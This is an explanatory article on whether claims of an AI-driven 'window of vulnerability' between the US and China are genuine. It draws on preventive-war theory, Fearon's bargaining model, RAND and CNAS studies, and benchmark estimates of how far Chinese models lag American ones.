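# How to tell whether a claimed AI window of vulnerability is genuine

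## What is an AI window of vulnerability?

A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state expects to be dangerously weaker than a rival because relative power is shifting against it. The phrase comes from American arguments of the 1970s about Soviet missiles, but the idea is much older. Scholars of international relations use it to explain some wars that governments start reluctantly because they expect a worse war later. Some analysts have recently applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that the United States and China are competing for a technology that could put one of them far ahead, and that the country that expects to fall behind may be tempted to act first, by sabotage or by force.

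Most versions of the claim concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, but writers define the required level differently. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, require human-level performance or better on a broad range of tasks, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare AGI with the most competent humans. A system could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one, so a claim that one country will "get there first" depends on which definition the speaker is using. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, and some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI.

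A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes it as specialised chips housed in massive data centres. Proposals to stop a rival's AI by force tend to target these data centres because they have fixed locations.

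### How a shift in power leads to war

In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera states the general hypothesis that the more the relative power of states fluctuates, the greater the risk of war. Power can shift because one state's forces or economy grow faster than its rival's, or because alliances change. His cases range from Sparta's fear of a rising Athens, the oldest, to modern ones such as Germany facing Russia in 1914 and Japan facing the United States in 1941.

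Leaders of a declining state expect to do worse in a later war than in one fought now. If they also think a later war is likely, fighting now starts to look like the better choice. Even if they don't attack, they bargain more recklessly because war now seems less bad to them. They also rush negotiations, and Van Evera cites the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939 as a case in which shortened talks ended without agreement.

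A settlement ought to suit both sides better than a war, but the rising state cannot make a binding promise to leave its neighbour alone. Nothing will hold it to the promise once it has grown strong, and the neighbour knows this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites work by the political scientist Robert Powell showing that bargaining can collapse into conflict for this reason even when both states have complete information. Better information can therefore remove the danger of an imagined window but not of a genuine one.

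An attack made on this reasoning is preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker fears that the rival is about to strike. Van Evera's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A government considering pre-emption can check whether the rival has mobilised troops and made aircraft ready to fly, but one considering prevention has to rely on a forecast of relative power, perhaps years ahead.

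The same shift gives the stronger side a window of opportunity, a period in which it can still use its advantage. One state may pass through both kinds of window. In 1914, for example, German leaders believed they had an advantage over Russia that was running out, and that a period of weakness would follow.

Patell and Guest put the choice into a simple model. State A will acquire a decisive advantage, large enough to impose its will on a rival that resists, and State B must decide beforehand whether to attack. If B attacks, it loses *c*. If B waits and A shows restraint, B loses nothing. If B waits and A uses its advantage to destroy B's sovereignty, B loses *V*, which is larger than *c*. Let *p* be the probability that A will turn aggressive once it has the power, however restrained it looks today. The expected loss from waiting is *pV*, so B does better to attack when *p* is greater than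 *c/V*. If B would lose a fifth as much from attacking as from being subjugated, the threshold is 20 per cent.

In the model, A is certain to gain its advantage and B's attack is certain to work, but real governments can't count on either. As Patell and Guest note, America's rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course for one, and that Washington would use it against them. Suppose a government gave each of these an even chance, provided the ones before it held. The probability of all three would then be 12.5 per cent, which is below the threshold. If its attack had only an even chance of stopping the American programme, the threshold would double to 40 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how sensitive the decision is to a government's beliefs about its rival's lead.

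### The two forms of the AI claim

In one form of the claim, the country that is behind may fear a rival's monopoly on AGI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out the premise that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Patell and Guest write that a foreign government might fear new weapons, devastating cyberattacks, sophisticated influence operations and perhaps an end to nuclear deterrence. They consider a decisive advantage far from certain, but their argument requires only that a rival believe in the threat strongly enough to act.

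A lead in AI can frighten a foreign state even when private companies hold it. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. According to a study they quote, Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning this fear into a system of deterrence. Under their strategy, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay written in reply, objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack one another to control AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

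In the claim's other form, the country that is ahead fears losing its lead. A commentary published by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, supposes that whichever country attains AGI could immediately win a live military conflict. That country might then be tempted to attack before its rivals attained AGI. The commentary uses the word "preemptively" for such an attack, but the attack's purpose would be preventive. It also raises the main objection, that a rival with nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate (a second-strike force) could still destroy the attacker.

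Belief in a race is strongest in the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that the leader in superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of months could be enough. Rendall and colleagues report that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI that year, modelled on the Manhattan Project. They find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American fears of being overtaken are based partly on a Chinese effort that does not yet exist.

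Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS and a national security official under President Obama, took the second form further than most. His *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 27 August 2026) divides the competition into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. Stokes accepts that the United States leads now, but considers that a surprise breakthrough could bring China to AGI first. In that case, he writes, Washington should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, even before China has AGI.

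An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, with an AI-written summary, is headlined *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) and says critics widely called the idea reckless. The headline makes the proposal sound more settled than it is. Stokes, a former White House official, formally recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and he wants planners to weigh the danger that strikes would lead to general war. He also argues that a country with AGI would not automatically gain geopolitical dominance, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. Even so, he is asking his government to study a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state over a technology that may not exist.

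### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash, in a study for the American research organisation RAND, asked whether the race for AGI makes war more likely. They took no position on whether AGI is coming, but worked out the political consequences if it is. According to the newsletter Import AI, which quotes the study at length, their framework has four variables: the character of the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and how strongly leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

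On this account, a state is most likely to attack preventively when it expects a large shift in power to leave it exposed to a hostile rival and believes it could prevent this by force without unacceptable harm to itself. Even a state that expects an enormous shift has no reason to attack if it cannot stop the rival's programme, or could do so only with ruinous harm to itself. States also usually remain calm when a large shift comes from an ally growing richer.

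Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios of preventive action. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but found preventive war relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The abstract of a retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both findings. Because the situation has no precedent, these findings are judgements rather than statistical estimates. The second finding goes against the common picture, in which the danger comes from a desperate country that is falling behind.

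The framework suggests a possible reason for the difference. A government that already has AGI has seen what the technology can do, and if AGI has improved its forces, an attack may achieve more with fewer losses. A government that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast. The strikes Stokes imagines, meant to keep China from reaching AGI first, would be an attempt to prevent a monopoly, so they would be the less likely kind.

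Other analysts disagree more about how likely war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme and an article by Burdette and three other colleagues at the low extreme. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group expects leaders to believe. In the RAND study, preventive attack is more likely when leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely when they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last.

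A RAND exercise suggests that such beliefs affect the advice officials would receive. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. The exercise is limited evidence about real decisions, since its participants risked nothing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, attribute the race itself to the same belief, that the first mover would gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage.

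*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AGI's benefits in war are easy to overstate, because armed forces adapt to one another and even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories. Policymakers who accepted this would have less reason to race for AGI or to attack a rival.

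### Common in perception, rare in reality

Van Evera writes in his notes that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality", and cites Bismarck's remark that preventive war usually amounts to suicide from fear of death. In *Causes of War*, he examines five conditions that raise the risk of war, including fluctuations in relative power. He argues that four of the five are rare today, though policymakers often believe they are present, and he blames these misperceptions for many modern wars.

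If he is right, a government that hears of a window should begin by doubting it, and weak evidence should not be enough to change its mind. Suppose that only 10 of 200 alarms about a rival's growing power are genuine, and that a warning sign, such as a sudden jump in the rival's technology, appears in nine of the 10 genuine cases and in 38, or a fifth, of the 190 false ones. Of the 47 alarms with the sign, only nine, about 19 per cent, are genuine. The sign appears in nearly every genuine case, but there are so many more false alarms that a useful sign must also be rare among them.

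Van Evera's judgement rests on past rivalries, and AI could be an exception. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI systems that improve AI research might set off an "intelligence explosion", in which one state gains a decisive advantage very quickly. No rivalry on Van Evera's list involved such a change. His finding is a reason to demand strong evidence for an AI window, but it cannot rule one out.

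Strong evidence may be hard to get. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and each could go to war believing it had a good chance of winning. Van Evera calls this error false optimism, and it is the only one of his five conditions that he considers common today.

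## What would have to be true for the window to be genuine?

A window of vulnerability is genuine if it gives the weaker side a sound reason to act. For that, five conditions must all hold: the lead in AI exists, it lasts or grows, the leader can convert it into a decisive advantage, the weaker side cannot offset that advantage, and acting now would leave the weaker side better off than waiting. Two governments could therefore agree about who is ahead and still disagree about whether a window exists.

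### How each condition can fail on its own

In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that their forces could defeat Japan's, and most European observers agreed. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian strength in north-east Asia, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. Its chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), points out that the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to more than 1. Russia turned down repeated Japanese offers because it wrongly believed it was superior, and it lost the war that followed. An AI lead could be just as illusory. Suppose a model scores far above its rivals on a test because its training data contained the questions. A frightened government might reason correctly about what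 a model that capable would let its owner do, even though the model is not that capable.

A lead can also be real but end too soon to matter. For example, a system might let its owner re-equip its armed forces at a steady pace over ten years, with decisive results if nobody else had it. If a rival copies the system after nine months and re-equips at the same pace, the leader's margin never exceeds nine months' worth of new equipment, about 7.5 per cent of the programme. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for the economic version of this problem, separating temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing advantages. The length of the lag isn't a complete guide, however, because a constant nine-month lag means a growing gap in capability if progress speeds up.

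Conversion fails when a country keeps the best models for years but gains little power from them. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* criticizes national security circles for picturing the contest as a sprint that the first country to introduce AGI will win. It describes a marathon instead, in which countries compete to spread AI through their societies. On that view, a country could build the best models throughout and still lose ground because its firms and ministries were slow to use them.

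A state has reason to fear a rival well before the rival could dominate the world, because the rival needs only enough power to impose its will on that one state. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a higher threshold. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is an advantage sufficient to achieve complete world domination.

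Even a large AI advantage may be useless against weapons the weaker side already has or forces it builds in response. The obvious example is a second-strike nuclear force. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argued that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. As a less drastic offset, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces, drawing on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They present this "Rideout" strategy as a way to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. If it succeeded, a country could be behind in AI without being vulnerable to the leader.

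Finally, suppose the weaker side really will be at its rival's mercy in five years. As Burdette and Demelash pointed out, even that is no reason for an attack that cannot stop the rival's programme. The rival might keep copies of its models at dozens of sites, so bombing its largest data centre would delay it by a few months and start a war that the attacker would lose. A leading state considering whether to exploit a window of opportunity also has to compare acting with waiting, and may gain more from keeping its advantage than from using it.

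### Four explanations of a claimed lead

When one country appears to be ahead, there are four possible explanations. The lead may be only apparent. It may be real but temporary. It may last but be indecisive, either because the leader cannot turn it into a usable advantage or because the rival can offset it. Or it may be decisive, meaning that it lasts, the leader can use it, and the rival cannot offset it. Even if the lead is decisive, an attack might not help.

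A record test score is consistent with all four explanations, so a government cannot use it to choose among them. The explanations also call for different policies. A government facing an apparent lead needs better measurements, and one facing a passing lead needs mainly to keep up its own research. If the lead is lasting but indecisive, money spent on countermeasures will do more good than a desperate effort to overtake. The question of using force arises only if the lead is decisive.

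Much writing about an AGI race does not separate these possibilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it from four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or will race. The assumption about decisive advantage holds only if the monopoly lasts long enough, the owner converts it into a strategic advantage, and nobody finds an offset. If the assumption is false, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, losing the race is much less frightening, because the winner could not dominate the other nations, at least if they acted together, and they might catch up over time.

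A government may also act on a mistaken belief. In another of the essays by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming first strike with AGI could provoke an attack even if such a strike were not feasible.

### Fearon's model of a shift in power

Political scientists have worked out an exact test for only one of the conditions, that acting now is better than waiting. Fearon assumed that both states are rational and agree completely about their relative power, and asked when the declining state would still choose war.

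In his model, states A and B repeatedly dispute something divisible, such as influence over a region, worth 1 in total per period. In each period A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war gets its way permanently. A would win a war today with probability *p*₁, but from the next period onwards its chance rises to *p*₂. War costs B an amount *c*, measured in the same units as the stake (unlike the *c* in Patell and Guest's model). Both states value something one period away at a fraction δ of its value today. If δ is 0.9, the entire stake over time is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10.

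If B fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c*, which is its chance of victory times the whole stake, less the cost of the war. If it waits, the best A can do for it today is to demand nothing, which is worth 1 to B. From the next period A will demand as much as B will bear without fighting. That amount is *p*₂ + *c*(1 − δ), and it rises with *c* because a state that dreads war will pay more to avoid one. Comparing the two totals, B attacks when

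δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

A promise of better terms later would not change the result, since A could not bind itself to keep it.

Suppose δ = 0.9 and each side has an even chance of victory today, so *p*₁ = 0.5. If A's chance rises to 0.55, the left side of the condition is 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005, so B would not attack even if war cost it nothing. If A's chance rises to 0.6, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.01*c*, so B attacks when *c* is below 4.

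The formula can fail for larger shifts. It holds only while A's later demand is at most 1, since A cannot take more than everything. For *p*₂ = 1, it wrongly implies that B should attack at any cost below 40, which is four times the value of the whole stake. When A is certain to win later, it takes everything from the second period on, and waiting gives B a total of 1. Fighting now gives B half of the stake less the cost, or 5 − *c*. B therefore attacks only if *c* is below 4, the same threshold as when A's later chance of winning is 0.6.

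| A's later chance of victory | B attacks only if war costs less than | As a share of the whole stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | never attacks | – |
| 0.57 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 0.58 | 2.2 | 22% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 40% |
| 1.00 | 4 | 40% |

With these numbers, the case for preventive war depends almost entirely on whether the shift is nearer to five percentage points or to ten. Beyond ten points, a bigger shift doesn't increase the losses B would accept to prevent it. Showing that AI would give one side total superiority, rather than a solid advantage, would therefore not strengthen the case for preventive war.

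The position of that narrow band depends on how much B cares about the future. War makes sense only if the shift raises A's chance of winning above *p*₁/δ. That threshold is about 0.556 here, but only 0.505 if δ is 0.99, so a patient government has reason to worry about smaller shifts. Patience doesn't greatly increase how much B can reasonably give up to fight. A state with an even chance of winning can expect to win at most half of the stake, so giving up more than half to fight is never worthwhile.

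### What the declining state is afraid of

Fearon stresses that B attacks in this model because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects A to attack. His main illustration is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow. Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but a stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, where its policy threatened Austria-Hungary's internal stability. A Russian promise to hold back would have been pointless because it was plainly unenforceable. Fearon doesn't claim that this reasoning alone produced the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria have its way against Serbia, and the fear of decline made them more willing to gamble on that.

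For AI, this means a rival may have a motive for preventive action even if it is sure the leader would never invade. It might expect the leader to use its advantage to get its way on trade terms, Taiwan or the rules for AI, and a promise not to attack would not address that fear.

Fearon argues that a rising state may prefer to transfer some of the sources of its strength, if it can, rather than face an attack. European powers of earlier centuries sometimes allowed each other compensating gains for this reason. An AI leader could in principle share chips or access to its models. But Fearon also notes that a concession can itself be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it believed Stalin would use the improved position to press for more. A country that hands over chips may likewise face a more capable rival in the next negotiation.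 Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism across the kinds of commitment problem that Fearon had treated separately.

### Between nuclear powers

Fearon's condition is hard to meet when the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The declining state is already indifferent at *c* = 4, and its losses in a nuclear exchange could easily exceed the whole stake, which is 10. No shift in power, however large or sudden, would then make a deliberate war worthwhile. The ceiling matters more than the formula here, because a reader who used the uncorrected figure of 40 would conclude that a war with losses of three times the stake could be rational.

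A threat to the state's existence would not by itself change this, even though the stake is far larger than influence over a region, because *c* is measured relative to the stake. The declining state would have to believe that it would lose less than 40 per cent as much in a nuclear war now as it would under its rival's domination. A government might believe that if it expected to destroy most of the rival's arsenal first, or if it regarded subjugation as worse than the loss of several cities. Either belief is possible, but each needs its own evidence, which evidence about AI models does not provide.

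The model may also overstate what a nuclear power loses by waiting. In the model, A makes all the demands, and B can only accept or fight. Fearon observes that if B could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack today. A second-strike force comes close to providing that commitment, at least when the weaker state's survival is at stake.

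Suppose a limited attack, such as sabotage or a strike on a few data centres, costs the attacker 1 if the conflict stays small and 20 if it becomes nuclear. With the same numbers as before, the expected cost stays below 4 only if the chance of escalation is below about 16 per cent. Even this overstates the case for attacking, because victory in Fearon's model settles the dispute for good, whereas sabotage might only delay the rival's programme. The decision would depend on a judgement about escalation, which the attacker may know very little about.

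*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from the same theory. It applies Fearon's two causes of war, private information and the inability to make binding promises, to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of what it calls pre-emptive war. The commitment problem certainly exists, but whether it leads to war depends on how much damage the war would do. If the damage would be ruinous, even a large expected shift in power would not make war worthwhile.

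### Shifts that nobody can see clearly

The states in Fearon's model know how far power will shift and when, but real governments have to estimate both, and they may suspect that the rival is hiding something.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), a theoretical article in *International Organization*, argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military, rather than from economic growth that would have happened anyway. If a rival can observe that decision perfectly, peace prevails, because the state expects a preventive attack if it invests and so doesn't invest. If the state can invest undetected, it may be tempted to build in secret and present its rival with the finished result. Knowing this, the rival may strike without conclusive evidence of a programme, so a state can suffer a preventive attack over a programme it doesn't have.

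The argument only partly fits AI. Private companies build frontier models for commercial reasons, so a government that feared an attack could not cancel the shift as it might cancel a weapons programme, and the threat of attack would deter less. Outsiders can also find a large data centre but cannot tell from satellite images whether a better training method is being used inside it. A rival might therefore see the whole investment and still not know whether it will produce a shift of five points or 20.

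Uncertainty about how far power will shift may make war less likely. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, another modelling paper, states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and take account of how unreliable those estimates are. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but models that assume states can foresee shifts in power predict too many wars. This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's finding because the two papers deal with different kinds of uncertainty. A government unsure how long a visible trend will continue has some reason to wait, but one that suspects a secret programme has less, because the evidence may arrive after the balance of power has changed.

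Secrecy about the best AI systems could create a danger that imprecise forecasts do not. Sarah Kreps, in her essay for the collection, says the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies in effect that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Both could be right, because a faster race would shorten the period of ambiguity but might also make competitors more secretive while it lasted.

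### Why the chances cannot simply be multiplied

An argument that depends on five conditions looks weak, since any of them may fail. The Rideout paper makes a similar objection to American plans to sprint for AGI. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a review on an anonymous blog, Frelinger and Mueller say that such plans assume that the United States will reliably reach AGI first, that the advantages will appear rapidly, that rivals will not take destabilising preventive action, that the advantage will be a durable monopoly, and that disruption to society will stay manageable. Each assumption may be plausible, but a strategy that needs all of them is fragile. The assumption about rivals concerns the same window of vulnerability from the American side, since a sprint succeeds only if the country being left behind decides not to act.

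Suppose each of the five assumptions has an 80 per cent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. But the separate figures don't show that they are independent, and on those figures alone the chance could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent. It would be 80 per cent if the assumptions always failed together. It would be zero if no two ever failed together, because the five 20 per cent chances of failure would then add up to 100 and the strategy would be certain to fail somewhere.

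The conditions for a genuine AI window are almost certainly linked, because the pace of progress affects most of them. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead is more likely to grow, the leader has more to convert, and the rival has less time to find an offset. The anonymous review raises this objection to Rideout, arguing that if AI can improve itself fast enough, riding out the transition "may merely postpone strategic irrelevance".

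A small example shows how much the link between the conditions can matter. Suppose fast progress has a probability of 20 per cent and slow progress 80 per cent. In the fast world, the lead has a 90 per cent chance of lasting and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of converting it. In the slow world, each chance is 10 per cent. Both conditions hold in 81 per cent of fast worlds and 1 per cent of slow ones, so the overall chance that both hold is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 17 per cent. Averaging over both worlds first gives each condition a 26 per cent chance, and multiplying those averages gives about 7 per cent, which is too low because it ignores the link.

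Multiplying the average probabilities produces a larger error with each condition that depends on the pace of progress. With four such conditions, it gives less than half of 1 per cent, while the correct figure is about 13 per cent. A sceptic who multiplies several modest probabilities can therefore make a serious danger look negligible.

The probabilities can be multiplied if each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. In the example, a lasting lead is strong evidence of the fast world, so it raises the chance of conversion from 26 to 65 per cent. Multiplying the 26 per cent chance that the lead lasts by 65 per cent gives the correct 17 per cent. An analyst should therefore ask how likely conversion is if the lead lasts, and how likely an offset is if the leader has already converted the lead.

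Links between the conditions can also lower the chance that they all hold. Fast progress might make an attack on the leader less useful, because the leader's defences would improve too. Acting now would then usually do little for the weaker side in the worlds where it had most to fear. Suppose that acting now would beat waiting in only 10 per cent of fast worlds but in 90 per cent of slow ones, where the leader is less formidable. The chance that the lead lasts and that acting now is the better choice is then 9 per cent, whereas multiplying the averages gives 19 per cent.

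Most of the uncertainty in the two-condition example comes from not knowing which world is real. The chance that the lead both lasts and converts is 5 per cent if the fast world has a probability of 5 per cent, and 33 per cent if it has a probability of 40 per cent.

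## How large is the American lead in AI models?

The first condition for a genuine window is that the lead exists. Most measurements made in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The figures differ largely because the testers compared different models on different tests, and at least one figure in the press is not based on any measurement.

### How a test score becomes a number of months

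In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a programmer who writes as yaroslavvb (2026) measures a lag as the time between the release of the follower's new model and the earliest date on which one of the leader's models scored at least as high. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It lagged 3.4 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had reached the same level. The best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The lag does not measure this nine-point gap, and nobody can convert the gap into months until a Chinese model reaches 60.

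Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using scores up to December 2025, it found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. In a comparison for 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were an average of four months behind closed ones. The two averages cover different groups of models and different periods, so they are not evidence that China has cut its lag from seven months to four. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag for open-weight models at three months, so that lag has grown slightly.

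Epoch's scores for individual models show how rough any such figure is. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, and it scored 149.9. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, so the lag was eight months. On 20 April another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The first American model at that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so the lag fell to five months. That three-month change came from a difference of 1.7 points between the two Chinese models, and Epoch's margin of error for each model is several points wide.

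The American frontier also moves in jumps. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, well above Kimi K2.6's 151.6, and Google had probably passed 151.6 some time before releasing it. A straight line from GPT-5's score to Gemini 3 Pro's crosses 151.6 in late September 2025, which would put Kimi K2.6 nearly seven months behind.

### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs its own tests and combines the results using item response theory, a method used in school examinations. The method assumes that each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the abilities that best fit all the results, then puts them on a scale where a model scoring 400 points higher than another has 10 times the odds of solving a given task.

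In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It gave equal weight to five domains: cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On that scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

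DeepSeek's own results suggest a smaller American lead. On the tests the company chose to report, V4 Pro roughly matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw any results.

GLM-5.2 caused a bigger stir in June. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the model "rocked the internet" with its apparent ability to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published three weeks after the release, found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber operations it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of just over four months.

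Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) obtained similar results for cyber operations alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to 10 months through most of 2025. This is not an estimate of the American lead in general, since a country could be four months behind in hacking and much further behind in scientific reasoning, or the reverse.

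In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. The test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models built attacks that could run any code an attacker chose for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 built none. The institutes gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score, which rests on this one test, a wide margin of error.

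### Tracing the press figures

In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch report for a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The source is probably a short study of 16 October listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The study's title gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If so, the figure doesn't measure intelligence in general. A lag also can't be calculated from those two models alone, because it requires an older American model that GLM-5.3 has matched.

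The same article's headline figure, that Chinese models are falling behind "by up to nine months", is a projection. Tom's Hardware starts from a lag of three to six months, which it attributes to Mozilla, and supposes that less access to chips and new barriers to distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could stretch it to nine. It names no test on which any Chinese model is nine months behind. Mozilla, announcing its report on open-source AI, put the gap with the top proprietary systems at 3 per cent, a difference in performance rather than time.

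Seven weeks before that article, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported the opposite. In it, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence said the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3 per cent, from 15 per cent earlier in the year. He compared a score of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the LiveBench test with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Such percentages depend heavily on the difficulty of the questions. In CAISI's April evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on a university's mathematics contest but scored less than half as much on a set of hacking challenges. LiveBench may show that China is close on the abilities it tests, but it cannot show how many months behind China is.

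### Why an unchanged lag can hide a growing gap

Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best score on Epoch's index rose by 9.4 points, a rate of about 13 points a year. At 14 points a year, a country six months behind is 7 points behind. If progress sped up to 28 points a year, the same six-month lag would be a gap of 14 points, and the country would have to cut its lag to three months to keep the gap at 7.

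A lag in months and a gap in points can also diverge when progress is uneven. In 2026 the open-weight models on Epoch's index trailed the best closed models by four months and eight points, though eight points is more than seven months of progress at the recent rate. A trailing government that looked only at the calendar would think itself closer to the lead than one that looked at the scores.

The effect of a larger gap depends on how hard the task is. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 460 points on CAISI's scale. With a gap of that size, the stronger model should solve about 12 per cent of tasks that the weaker one solves 1 per cent of the time. If the gap doubled to 920 points, that figure would rise to about 67 per cent. On tasks that the weaker model solves half the time, the same doubling would raise the stronger model's success rate only from 93 to 99.5 per cent. A growing lead would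 therefore appear first on very hard tasks, and a test made up of moderately hard ones could miss it.

### What distorts the estimates

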